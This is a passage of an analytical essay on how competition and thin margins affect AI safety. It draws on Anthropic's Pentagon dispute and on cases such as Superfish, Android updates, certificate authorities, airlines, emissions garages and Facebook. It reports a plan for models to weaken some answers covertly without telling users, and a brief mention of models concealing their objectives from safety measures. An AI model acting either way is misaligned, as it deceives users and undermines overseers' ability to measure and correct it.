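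Even so, more than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with the company. That is a tiny fraction of the more than 300,000 business customers it had, according to VentureBeat, but a few large customers provide most of the revenue. One pharmaceutical company asked to shorten its contract by ten months, according to Deccan Chronicle.

Why these customers pulled back matters more than how many did. The financial technology company that halved its contract said the "situation" with the Pentagon had made it unwilling to commit more money to Claude. It presumably had no plans to build autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limits didn't restrict it. It wanted to avoid depending on a supplier in a fight with the government. Most of the commercial losses therefore show how much business a company can lose by angering a very powerful customer. The lost defense contracts are better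 evidence of how much it can lose by selling a model with restrictions.

A loss of $150 million a year from those contracts is about 0.3% of the $47 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic had reached by May, and the whole public sector business would have been about 1%. The company kept growing quickly, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

In its prospectus that autumn, Anthropic still warned that it might suffer material losses because of the government's actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also told investors that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protections in their contracts, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). We can't infer from these warnings how many customers had left, because they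 describe only what could happen.

People who admired Anthropic's position could have offset some of the loss by subscribing to Claude. At $20 a month, replacing $150 million would take 625,000 new subscribers who stayed for a year, or 3.75 million who left after two months. A burst of downloads after a news story is therefore worth little unless people subscribe and keep paying. Some new subscribers would also have joined for other reasons, such as curiosity about a product in the news.

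### Limits that customers couldn't see

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not a supply-chain risk under the law. Anthropic was less upfront in June, when it planned to have its new models, including Claude Fable 5, give weaker help with some AI development without telling the user.

A company can work around a refusal by rewording the question or sending it to another model, but it won't know to do so if the model's answer is deliberately weakened without notice. An engineer who gets such an answer may spend days rewriting prompts or give up on a good idea, believing the model can't produce anything better. For a company that builds its products on Claude, this is a business continuity problem because it can't plan for hidden limits.

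Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations, implies a large effect on a few customers. The policy would have weakened at least 30% of the answers these organizations received if they sent as many requests as the average customer, and at least 3% if they sent ten times as many.

An ordinary buyer would have had almost no chance of discovering the policy by testing. Even if the affected requests had been spread evenly, a trial of 1,000 requests would most likely have included none. Unaffected companies could still reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would later apply a similar limit to their own fields. That concern may be why Anthropic quickly apologized and promised to make the limits visible, even though their direct effect was small. Once buyers can see a limit, they can decide whether to accept it, and rivals can advertise that they don't have it.

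It is very hard to tell whether the policy drove customers away because, according to Business Standard, Fable 5 was one of two models Anthropic withdrew that month under export controls. A company that moved to a rival in June may have been angry about the hidden limits or just needed a working model.

Anthropic could separate the effect of the hidden limits from that of the shutdown by comparing how much different customers' use of Claude recovered after the models returned in July. Companies that develop AI had reason to worry about both, whereas law firms had reason to worry mainly about the shutdown. If the AI developers' use recovered much less than the law firms' did, the hidden limits would be a plausible explanation. But AI developers also try new models more eagerly than lawyers do, so the comparison would need to account for how often each group switched models before June.

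A customer who has lost some trust in a supplier may also keep it and add a second one. In the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, 81% of companies were testing or using models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. They attribute this mainly to models having different strengths. But having several suppliers also makes it easier to move work away from one gradually, which wouldn't show up in a count of canceled contracts.

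### Safety for people who aren't customers

Buyers' answers about "security and safety" are weak evidence of how much they value protecting people outside their own company. The category in Menlo's 2024 survey could include that protection, but most companies probably had their own data in mind. The main criterion in the survey by Fu and colleagues was security, privacy and compliance, which a model could meet even if it readily explained how to culture a dangerous virus.

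Buyers' behavior is more discouraging. British and American evaluators found that the safeguards on leading Chinese open-weight models did little to prevent hacking, yet American firms have sent these models more of their work. Few of those firms may have read the evaluations, but if many customers had been looking for models with strong protections for third parties, they would have had a reason to.

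Even a customer who cared about safety would struggle to check it. To test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a shop would need to hire biologists and ask questions that might get its account closed. It wouldn't find out from years of using the model to answer questions about parcels. Economists call something like this a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are an example, since many drivers can't tell whether the part a mechanic replaced was worn out.

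Buyers of credence goods depend on the seller's word or on outside inspectors, but AI companies aren't always sure how safe their own models are. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior, and that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". An honest system card could therefore become less informative as models improve, even if it gets longer.

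Employees may put more pressure on a company than customers do. They can see the safety work, and AI companies compete hard to hire them. Axios reported unease among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon, and BGR described dismay inside OpenAI after it agreed to take Anthropic's place. Dozens of AI scientists and researchers from OpenAI and Google, both competitors of Anthropic, also wrote to the judge in its support.

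If 200 researchers who each earn $1 million a year would accept 10% less to work for a company whose limits they support, those limits would save the company $20 million a year. That is far less than the $150 million in annual revenue Anthropic expected to lose from the Defense Department. However, revenue isn't profit, and losing a few important researchers could cost a company much more than their salaries. But signing a letter is much easier than resigning or taking a pay cut.

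## Computers, phones, web certificates and airlines: hidden quality and thin margins

Buyers struggled to check the safety of other products before AI models. Competing laptops, phones, web certificates and airline tickets have all looked much alike to buyers despite hidden differences, and we know more about how these older markets turned out.

### Lenovo's hidden advertising software

Someone buying a Windows laptop can compare prices, screens and processors, and several brands usually sell nearly identical machines. If competition leaves little profit on each one, even a small payment for preinstalling another company's program is tempting. Suppose a $500 laptop earns its maker $15. An extra $1 for preinstalling a program would raise that profit by about 7%. If the laptop earned $150, the same dollar would add less than 1%.

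In August 2014, Lenovo, one of the world's largest computer makers, began selling some laptops in the US with VisualDiscovery, a program made by the company Superfish, preinstalled. When a user's cursor passed over a picture of a product on a shopping site, the program showed ads for similar products. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc*, alleges that more than 750,000 Americans bought laptops with the program installed.

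VisualDiscovery intercepted traffic between the browser and the website so that it could put ads on encrypted pages. A browser normally checks a site's certificate, a file used to confirm the site's identity, and warns the user if something is wrong. VisualDiscovery replaced each site's certificate with its own and didn't properly check the original, so users got no warning about fake sites. The first version, which was on more than half of the laptops, also used the same encryption key on every machine. Security researchers cracked the key's password in less than an hour. An attacker who had done the same could have impersonated a bank to any of those laptops.

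Buyers had almost no chance of noticing the program. Lenovo didn't mention it before the sale, and it had no icon. A pop-up on the user's first visit to a shopping site included a small opt-out link, but using it stopped only the ads, not the interception.

According to the FTC, Lenovo didn't know about the flaws either, because it hadn't looked for them. Superfish had warned that antivirus companies might block one of the program's components, but Lenovo approved the component without asking for more information. The FTC alleged that "relatively low-cost security measures" would have revealed the problem. So Lenovo could presumably have afforded to check, however thin its margins were.

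It is also unclear how much money was involved. Lenovo said its relationship with Superfish was "not financially significant" and that it had wanted to improve users' experience. The blog post *Tearing Down Lenovo's Superfish Statement* replied that money was the only reason for the relationship. *In re Lenovo Adware Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2016) describes allegations by buyers who sued Lenovo. They alleged that the company routinely took payments for preloading software and that it signed a profit-sharing agreement with Superfish in June 2014 despite some executives' concerns. The alleged deal fits the argument that thin margins push companies to cut corners, but Lenovo might have made the same deal with higher margins.

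Experts were the first to object. In September 2014, an IT manager at a major bank complained that the program was intercepting secure connections, according to the lawsuit. By December, Lenovo was installing a new version that left encrypted sites alone, but the FTC alleged that it neither updated the laptops it had already sold nor stopped shipping those with the old version. Researchers published the flaws on February 19, 2015, and Lenovo stopped shipping laptops with the program at about the same time. Private complaints had led only to a partial fix for future buyers, and it took publicity to end the shipments, though some shops were still selling the laptops in June.

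The legal penalties took much longer. In September 2017, the FTC and 32 state attorneys general settled with Lenovo (FTC, 2017). Lenovo had to get users' consent for this kind of software and run a security program for 20 years, with outside audits. The FTC couldn't fine a company for a first offense (Next TV, *Lenovo Settles FTC Pop-Up Ad Software Complaint*), but the states could, and Lenovo paid them $3.5 million (WSGR). Lenovo also agreed to pay buyers $7.3 million in a proposed settlement of their lawsuit (Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Lenovo Reaches Proposed $8.3 Million Settlement Agreement*).

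Together, these payments come to about $14 for each laptop sold in the US with the program. If the program had earned Lenovo $1 per laptop, a company certain of getting caught would have refused the deal, but a company that saw a 1 in 20 chance of getting caught would have expected to pay about 72 cents per laptop and accepted the deal.

The court also ruled that buyers could sue because the program slowed their laptops and invaded their privacy, but not over the risk of future attacks, which the judge considered too speculative. This was only one ruling, but if other courts reason the same way, private lawsuits will do little to discourage an AI company from taking a risk that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

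The flaw endangered Lenovo's own customers, so it was a failure of safety that protects the buyer, which markets should be best at rewarding. An AI provider could make a similar choice, for example by quietly passing a shop's chatbot conversations to advertisers. The shop would be even less likely to find out, because researchers can examine a laptop but not a provider's servers. But a hosted model would be easier to repair. Lenovo's customers had to run a special removal tool because uninstalling the program left the flaws in place.

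### Android phones that stopped getting updates

People who buy Android phones depend on the manufacturer for security fixes after it already has their money. Many manufacturers sell phones with this same operating system, which Google develops. Google can publish a fix for a security flaw, but in most cases the phone's manufacturer has to adapt the fix and send it out. A shopper can judge the camera and the price on the day of purchase, but not whether the manufacturer will still be sending updates two years later.

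Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015), in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, measured how often manufacturers provided security updates. They collected data from 20,400 devices whose owners had installed a research app, and checked which versions of Android were vulnerable to 11 critical flaws. Between July 2011 and July 2015, an average of 87.7% of devices were exposed to at least one flaw. That figure excludes devices that might have received a fix without moving to a version known to be safe. The average device received only 1.26 updates a year.

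An exposed phone hasn't necessarily been attacked. The owner may have to install a malicious app or use an unsafe network before an attack can work. But the sample probably made Android look a little better than it was, because it included a larger share of newer versions than Google's own figures did.

To compare manufacturers, Thomas and colleagues gave each one a score out of 10:

$$\text{score} = 4f + 3u + \frac{6}{1+e^{m}}$$

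Here *f* is the share of devices free of known critical flaws, *u* is the share running the newest version that the manufacturer has shipped on any of its devices, and *m* is the average number of known flaws that the manufacturer hasn't yet fixed on any device. A perfect manufacturer would score 10, with *f* and *u* equal to 1 and *m* equal to 0. The following table shows some of the results.

| Maker or product line | Free of known critical flaws | On the newest version | Flaws not fixed on any device | Score |
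|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Nexus devices | 39% | 48% | 0.56 | 5.17 |
| LG | 22% | 33% | 0.62 | 3.97 |
| Samsung | 13% | 4% | 0.61 | 2.75 |
| HTC | 14% | 10% | 0.87 | 2.63 |
| Symphony | 0% | 8% | 5.00 | 0.30 |
| Walton | 0% | 9% | 6.00 | 0.27 |

The Galaxy Nexus and one version of HTC's Desire HD started with the same release of Android. Over the following years, Thomas and colleagues saw 49 different versions on the Galaxy Nexus, while the HTC phone received a single update, in early 2012.

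Manufacturers were the main cause of delay in Android updates. A new version took 350 days to reach half of all devices, but once it appeared on one phone of a given model, half of the phones of that model had it within 30 days. Owners were evidently willing to install updates when they got them.

Thomas and colleagues compare this to a "market for lemons", in which sellers know which products are bad and buyers don't. Even professional buyers lacked the information they needed. The British government's computer security advisers recommended choosing manufacturers that shipped updates promptly, but didn't say which ones did. The scores were an attempt to provide that information.

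Google could partly protect phones without the manufacturers' help by checking apps in its Play Store for malicious code. Light Blue Touchpaper's *87% of Android devices insecure because manufacturers fail to provide security updates* credits Google with reducing many of the risks, but says this wasn't enough. Manufacturers have since begun to compete on how long they will support a phone. Google promised seven years of updates for its Pixel 8 in 2023, and Samsung matched this with the Galaxy S24 a few months later. Shoppers can now compare phones on this part of their hidden quality, although they still can't learn from these promises how quickly each fix will arrive.

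Open-weight models resemble Android phones, because unsafe copies stay in use until the people running them install a safer version. Providers can update hosted models directly, and their customers pay as they go, so a business that learns of a neglected flaw can switch providers the next month. A phone owner has already paid and can switch manufacturers only when buying the next phone. We should therefore expect AI providers to do better than phone makers did at maintaining the safety features that protect buyers, provided customers find out about the flaws.

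### Certificates: the same product at very different prices

The certificates that VisualDiscovery replaced come from companies and other organizations called certificate authorities. An authority checks that the person requesting a certificate controls the website, then signs the certificate. Browser makers keep lists of the authorities they trust, and a browser accepts certificates that it can trace back to an authority on its maker's list.

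The system had a serious weakness because any trusted authority could vouch for any site. Even if a bank bought its certificate from the most careful authority, a criminal could trick or hack a careless one into issuing a false certificate for the bank, and browsers would accept that one too.

*Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain* (Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues, 2013) estimated that 200 to 300 organizations could issue certificates. If 200 organizations each had an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in every year, the chance of at least one break-in in a given year would be 86.6%. Making the bank's own certificate authority perfectly secure would lower that only to 86.5%.

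Web certificates of the same type were technically perfect substitutes, and buyers couldn't tell which certificate authorities were secure. Choosing a secure one would hardly have protected them anyway. These conditions seem likely to cause a price war, and various researchers had claimed that authorities were in a race to the bottom. Asghari and colleagues tested this claim with about 1.5 million certificates collected in 2010 and list prices from early 2013.

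| What the authority checks | Lowest price | Average price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the web address | $0 | $81 | $249 |
| The organization behind the site | $38 | $258 | $1,172 |
| The organization, under stricter rules | $100 | $622 | $1,520 |

The cheapest certificate authorities generally had tiny market shares, while Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo together had more than three-quarters of the market. GoDaddy charged about a tenth of what the market leaders did for the strictest type of certificate, but had only about 5% of sales. It had 40% of sales for the simplest type, perhaps because it could sell certificates along with its web hosting. List prices exaggerate some of the price differences, because resellers often offered discounts.

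Asghari and colleagues explain that customers were buying more than the certificate. A multinational company might have thousands of web addresses and dozens of legal entities, each with its own billing and tax rules, and the largest authorities helped manage this. A well-known brand also gave managers some protection from blame if something went wrong. A few hundred dollars was small compared with the cost of installing and managing certificates.

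So these buyers were willing to pay for apparent security, but the authorities had little reason to provide actual security. Some authorities advertised warranties for website visitors who lost money because of a wrongly issued certificate, but Asghari and colleagues found no case in which an authority had paid. A high price gives a seller something to lose, as in Klein and Leffler's model, but that only helps if someone can detect bad quality and punish the seller for it.

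### DigiNotar and the power to expel

In the summer of 2011, a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, and created 531 false certificates for sites including Google, Facebook and the CIA. Investigators found that DigiNotar had failed to install 30 critical updates and had no antivirus protection. It had still passed its regular audits, so audits alone don't guarantee that a safety floor works.

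The victims were mostly people who had never dealt with DigiNotar. The EU's cybersecurity agency said the breach had exposed the communications of "millions of citizens", and some experts feared for the lives of activists in Iran. Because the harm fell mostly on third parties, DigiNotar might have survived if only its customers could have punished it. But browser makers stopped trusting its certificates, which made them worthless. Its customers, including much of the Dutch government, had to find and replace tens of thousands of certificates in about a week.

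Hackers also broke into Comodo, GlobalSign and Verisign, all much larger authorities, but browser makers didn't expel them. Removing a market leader would have cut users off from a large part of the web. Asghari and colleagues argue that this lower risk of expulsion made the largest authorities more attractive to customers, who had seen how disruptive DigiNotar's expulsion was. The industry's security failures may therefore have helped some of the authorities that were breached.

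Browser makers could punish even a market leader, though, if they gave websites enough time to move. In 2017, after disputes over how Symantec had issued certificates, Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting them, and Symantec sold the business to a competitor. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already removed a smaller authority, StartCom, in October 2016, and StartCom closed at the start of 2018.

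Web certificates most resemble AI when it comes to third-party safety. If nine AI providers refuse to help with a weapon and a tenth agrees, the nine refusals may protect nobody. But an attacker who has to use a weaker AI model may fail, whereas a false certificate from a tiny authority fooled browsers just as well as one from Symantec. A careful AI company with the best model can therefore protect outsiders in a way that a careful certificate authority couldn't.

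But AI has no equivalent of the browser makers. Cloud companies and app stores can refuse to carry a model, and a government can order a provider to withdraw one, but nobody can stop a local model from answering the person who runs it. With no one able to expel careless sellers, third parties have to rely on the law or on the sellers' restraint.

The certificate market also suggests that AI companies could keep charging different prices for nearly identical models. A shop might pay more for a famous provider because it offers better support or because nobody will blame the manager who chose it. The higher price would give the provider money for safety but not much reason to spend it that way.

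Certificates later became even more of a commodity when Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, began issuing them automatically and for free. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* (Aertsen, 2016) studies Let's Encrypt's first year and argues that technical complexity and poor economic incentives had delayed the spread of encryption. Free, automated certificates let a small website encrypt its visitors' connections with much less work and without paying for a brand, but they don't stop a careless authority from vouching for the wrong site.

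In this case, commoditization made a protection easier to get. The same could happen with a free, ready-made filter that stops chatbots from leaking addresses, since shops would want to install it. A free filter that blocks weapons requests would probably spread more slowly, since shops would gain nothing from it.

### Airline profits and later accidents

Airlines provide better evidence than the cases above on whether a company becomes less safe when its profits fall. None of those cases measures this, but governments have counted airline accidents for decades. Travelers can easily compare fares and departure times, but they can't see how often an airline services its engines or how well it trains its pilots.

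Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin the year before, meaning the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and taxes. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident can itself reduce profits. Her model of the expected number of accidents was

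$$E(n) = D\,e^{X\beta}$$

where *D* is the number of flights in thousands. *X* stands for the airline's characteristics, including its earlier margin, the average length of its flights and its experience, and β measures how strongly each one affects the accident rate. Rose also allowed for changes over time that affected every airline, such as better aircraft.

Higher profits were followed by fewer accidents. When an airline's profit margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical variation in the data, its accident rate was about 7% lower the next year. For an airline with the average rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. Accident rates were falling by about 7% a year anyway, so an unusually bad year for profits set an airline back by roughly one year.

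This estimate was fairly uncertain, and good managers might be better at both making money and preventing accidents. Rose therefore also compared each airline with its own long-run average. The effect became larger and clearer, which suggests that differences between good and bad managers don't explain it. The following table shows what her estimates predict after an airline's margin falls by five percentage points.

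| Size of airline | Flights per year | Change in accidents, comparing airlines | Change in accidents, comparing each airline with its own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under 75,000 | +12% | +15% |
| Medium | 75,000 to 225,000 | +4% | +9% |
| Large | Over 225,000 | 0% | +3% |

Only the 15% and 9% are statistically distinguishable from zero. The accident data alone weren't enough to show that size made a difference, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that don't kill or seriously injure anyone or badly damage the plane. These were about 29 times as common as accidents in the 1980s. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents. The association was weaker for medium-sized airlines, and large ones reported more incidents when their profits were higher.

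Incident reports are an imperfect measure of airline safety, since a careful airline may report more of what goes wrong. Airlines also reported almost no incidents on international flights, probably in part because US regulators found it harder to notice unreported ones.

Rose suggests that large airlines may have had easier access to money in bad years, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, may have watched them more closely. Her data couldn't show which explanation was right, but if it was the second, well-enforced minimum safety standards can weaken the link between profits and safety.

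A later study by Madsen, a researcher at BYU, covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, he found that airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or exceeded its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Accidents were therefore most likely when an airline was close to its goal, perhaps because a small saving on safety could then be enough to reach it. If AI companies behave similarly, a company trying to meet a quarterly target might be more tempted to shorten its testing than one that is losing billions.

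Rose's results support the claim that thin margins can reduce safety, but they apply only loosely to AI. A small airline in a bad year may be unable to borrow, whereas the largest AI companies have raised enormous sums while losing money. These companies may be more like the large airlines she studied, although no agency inspects them as the FAA inspects airlines. Smaller AI developers with little cash and less public attention are probably closer to the airlines where she found an effect.

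Airlines also have strong reasons to prevent crashes, which endanger their passengers and crew, raise their insurance premiums and attract wide publicity. Safety is therefore a worthwhile investment for an airline, but one it may be unable to afford in a bad year. An AI company, by contrast, could drop a filter against weapons misuse just as easily in a profitable year.

Even for airlines, detecting an effect of about 7% took 30 years of records and nearly 1,000 accidents. Researchers may eventually be able to estimate how profits affect data leaks and other common AI failures, but they couldn't do the same for catastrophes unless many had already happened.

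## Software patches, vehicle inspections and social networks: which way customers moved

Rose's airline study measured how safety changes when a company's profits fall, not when it gains rivals. Other researchers have found that rivals mostly made software companies fix security flaws faster but made garages inspect cars less strictly.

### When several companies share a flaw

One security flaw often affects products from several companies because they built on the same code. Each company then has to write its own patch, and customers can see who was slow. To measure competition, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, counted how many other companies each flaw affected, separating direct rivals from companies in other markets. Both groups influenced how long a company took to release its patch. The data covered many kinds of software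 from 2000 to 2003, according to Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*.

An earlier version of the study, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated that competition brought patches forward by 52 days on average, because users punish companies that lag behind their rivals. It estimated that the threat of disclosure brought them forward by about another 24 days. As with the Firefox fixes, one company's patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then exploit it in every product that still has it. A company can therefore put pressure on a software maker even if they are in different markets and don't compete for customers.

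Deliberate disclosure works similarly. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* reports that making a flaw public multiplies the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. For example, if the chance rose from 1% a day to 2.5%, the median wait would fall from about 69 days to 27. Companies also responded faster to more severe flaws.

But new rivals can also slow patches by taking sales. A patch costs about the same to write however many customers need it, and in the 2005 version, a company with 10% more sales released its patch about 2.5 days sooner. If that relationship held over a much wider range, a company with a tenth of another's sales would take about 60 days longer, more than the 52 days gained from competition. So many tiny sellers might not release patches faster than a few large ones.

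The speed of patches also doesn't show how many flaws a product had when it went on sale. *Sell First, Fix Later*, a theoretical paper by Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), finds that a monopolist releases a product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. With two competitors, the one whose product is worth more to customers releases earlier and with more bugs, then spends more on patches. Customers may be happy with this if a patch arrives before the bug does much damage. It is worse for the victims of a failure that no patch can undo, or for users of an open-weight model that its developer can't recall.

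### Browsers, where more rivals meant slower patches

In contrast to Arora and colleagues, Jo found that web browser makers patched flaws faster when they had fewer competitors. Browsers are free and their makers earn money mainly from search advertising, so the makers compete on quality. In 586 cases from 2007 to 2016 in which a research program had told a browser maker about a flaw, makers released a patch about five days sooner when they had one fewer competitor. This benefit shrank when the maker dominated the market.

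Jo explains this with a model in which each browser maker chooses how much security to provide. Some users stay with their browser whatever happens, and the rest divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to how secure each one is. Each maker's best choice is

$$s = \sqrt{(1-B)\,\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,\frac{a}{\varphi}}$$

Here *n* is the number of makers, *B* is the share of users who are loyal (they never switch), *a* is the revenue from each user, and φ measures how expensive security is. The following table is scaled so that the level with two makers and no loyal users is 100.

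| Share of users who never switch | 1 maker | 2 makers | 3 makers | 5 makers | 10 makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 94 | 80 | 60 |
| 50% | 0 | 71 | 67 | 57 | 42 |
| 75% | 0 | 50 | 47 | 40 | 30 |

A monopolist spends nothing on security because its users cannot switch to another maker. When a second maker enters the market, both have a reason to invest, but each additional maker leaves the others a smaller share to compete for.

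Commoditization tends to bring both more sellers and easier switching, which have opposite effects in this model. Moving from two makers with half their users locked in to five makers with no users locked in raises the level from 71 to 80. With ten makers, the level would fall to 60, even with no users locked in.

Jo's data are much weaker than the model. Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of the 586 cases, so the result mostly reflects how quickly Microsoft patched one product as its competition changed. Jo allowed for a steady trend and for the severity of each flaw, but Microsoft might have improved its patching for other reasons in the years when it had fewer rivals. The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), uses data from 2009 to 2018 and reaches the same conclusion.

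The two sets of results may not conflict. Arora and colleagues counted companies with the same flaw, while Jo counted every browser with more than 0.5% of the market, whether or not it shared the flaw. Rivals probably speed up patches most when customers can compare how several companies handle the same problem.

### Garages with rivals nearby

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. A garage that fails a car protects people nearby from pollution but annoys the owner, who has to pay for repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't win customers by charging less.

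Bennett and colleagues measured competition by counting the other garages within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Garages had an average of 1.6 such rivals. The study found that each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for differences such as the car's model, age and mileage. Since 93% of cars passed, about 7,000 of every 100,000 would normally fail, and one more rival would let roughly 90 of those through. The first rival had about three times that effect.

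Garages had a good reason to be lenient, because owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needed over $2,200 of service and repairs a year, and about half of that would be gross profit. If failing the car lowers a garage's chance of keeping this business by five percentage points, the garage loses about $55 a year in expected gross profit, at least twice the price of the test.

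Several comparisons suggest that competition, rather than cleaner cars in busy neighborhoods, raised pass rates. Some garages belonged to city governments, universities and utilities, and tested only their owners' vehicles. They had no customers to lose, and they didn't pass more cars when other garages were nearby. Owners of luxury cars were less likely than other drivers to switch garages, and extra rivals didn't raise the pass rate for their cars either.

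The best evidence comes from a change in the rules. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but the car's computer then shows that some of its self-checks are incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one for newer cars, which made cheating harder with the newer cars. For each additional competitor, the pass rate was about 0.25 percentage points higher for the older cars and almost unchanged for the newer ones. Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't definitively show that competition caused the leniency. If it did, the stricter limit removed nearly all of the effect without any garages having to close.

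Garages in their first year responded to each extra rival about four times as strongly as established ones did, but a newcomer with no rivals nearby passed almost one percentage point fewer cars than an established garage would. Bennett and colleagues estimate that newcomers became more lenient than established garages only when they had at least five rivals within 0.2 miles, and most garages had far fewer. These results only partly support their conclusion that newcomers lead the "race to the bottom".

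Nearby competition also explains only a small part of the problem. Bennett and colleagues estimate that it led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years, or about 2% of the number of failed tests. But the pass rate at garages that tested only their own vehicles was about four percentage points lower than at public garages, even after adjusting for model, age and mileage. City and utility vehicles may get heavier use than private cars, which could explain some of the gap. Still, if even a quarter of it was due to leniency, depending on customers at all mattered more than having several rivals nearby.

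Carmakers seem to respond to competition in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. One measure of competition was the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead.

### How far a refusal is like a failed test

A customer whose request an AI model refuses is much like a driver whose car fails inspection. The customer notices at once and can try another provider within minutes, while anyone the refusal protects will never hear about it. A provider that wants to keep its customers therefore has the same reason to be lenient as a garage that inspects cars.

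One difference is that it was illegal for a garage to pass a dirty car. New York audited garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. AI providers mostly decide for themselves which requests to refuse, so there is less to stop them from being lenient.

Another difference is that nearly everyone with a failing car wants it to pass inspection, while very few AI customers want help with a weapon. Suppose a provider earns a margin of $10 million a month. If customers who bring in 0.01% of that would leave because it refuses to discuss making nerve agents, the refusal costs $1,000 a month. If the provider also blocks ordinary chemistry questions, and customers who bring in 2% would leave over that, blocking those questions costs $200,000 a month. Competition therefore puts far more pressure on broad refusals than on narrow ones.

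Some of that pressure is good. Refusing to say which cleaning products are dangerous to mix is like failing a clean car at an inspection, and everyone benefits if the provider stops. So a fall in a model's overall refusal rate doesn't by itself show that competition has made it less safe. Researchers would need to count refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately, much as Bennett and colleagues adjusted for the condition of the cars.

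The fixed price may also have made garages more lenient, because they had few other ways to attract customers. An AI provider can instead cut its price or improve its model, at least until models are nearly alike and prices are close to cost. By then each new customer brings in little profit. But garages could make up for cheap tests with years of repair work, and a provider that sells other services to its AI customers might have a similar reason to please them.

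In a theoretical paper, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that markets with many small companies aren't vulnerable to misconduct if companies respond to new rivals by specializing, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional reaction. Helping someone make a nerve agent would horrify most people who work at an AI company, but slightly loosening a filter probably wouldn't. This is another reason to expect the narrowest and most serious refusals to last longest.

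### Facebook's privacy promises

Arora and colleagues and Bennett and colleagues studied the effects of more competition. The legal scholar Dina Srinivasan examines the opposite case in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), arguing that Facebook used privacy to win users and withdrew it after its rivals were gone and users had nowhere else to go.

Facebook opened in 2004 to students with a university email address, while anyone could join its larger rival MySpace. In its early privacy policy, Facebook promised not to use cookies, the small files that let websites recognize a browser, to collect users' private information. In 2007, it launched Beacon, which showed users' purchases on other websites to their friends. Users protested, and the company soon made Beacon easier to avoid, then shut it down in 2009. When Facebook's "Like" button spread to other websites in 2010, the company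 could tell which pages its users visited, but it said it wasn't using the button to track them. In June 2014, it announced that it would use this browsing data to target ads. By then MySpace had declined and Google's rival network was struggling.

Srinivasan's main evidence is that Facebook backed down when users could leave and went ahead when they couldn't. She treats the loss of privacy as a kind of price increase, since a monopolist that charges nothing can still demand more data. A person who wanted to leave would have had to persuade their friends to leave too, which is much harder than learning to use another website.

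However, the timing also fits other explanations. Facebook sold shares to the public in 2012 and then had to show investors that its advertising revenue could grow. Other websites and advertising companies, including small ones with plenty of competitors, were also tracking people across the web, so Facebook might have done it even if MySpace had survived.

It is also unclear how much users valued the promise. Many students probably joined because their classmates had, and Facebook gave up little by making the promise early on because it had no large tracking business. In 2012, the company let users vote on whether to abolish their right to vote on changes to its policies. About 88% of voters opposed this, but fewer than 1% of users voted, and Facebook had said it would ignore the result unless 30% did. Both Srinivasan's supporters and her critics can therefore cite the vote as evidence.

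Facebook retreated from Beacon amid bad publicity and a lawsuit, so we can't be sure that it feared losing users to a rival. It also weakened privacy while it still had competition. In 2009, for example, it made more of people's profiles public by default.

Whether Facebook became a monopoly is also disputed. In November 2025, a federal judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had a monopoly in social networking, partly because people could also use TikTok and YouTube. The ruling concerned the market at that time, so it doesn't settle whether users had a good alternative in 2014.

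Srinivasan's account is weaker evidence than either of the other two cases because it concerns one company and has no comparison group like the garages that tested only their own vehicles. But it fits Jo's result that the benefits of having fewer rivals shrink when one company dominates.

### What these cases predict for AI

| | Software patches | Vehicle inspections | Facebook's privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
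| Who the safety benefits | Mostly the customer | People who breathe the air | The user |
| What the customer can see | The delay, once a flaw is public | Whether the car passed | The promises, but not most of the tracking |
| How easily the customer can leave | Varies by product | Easily, at the next test | With difficulty, because friends stay behind |
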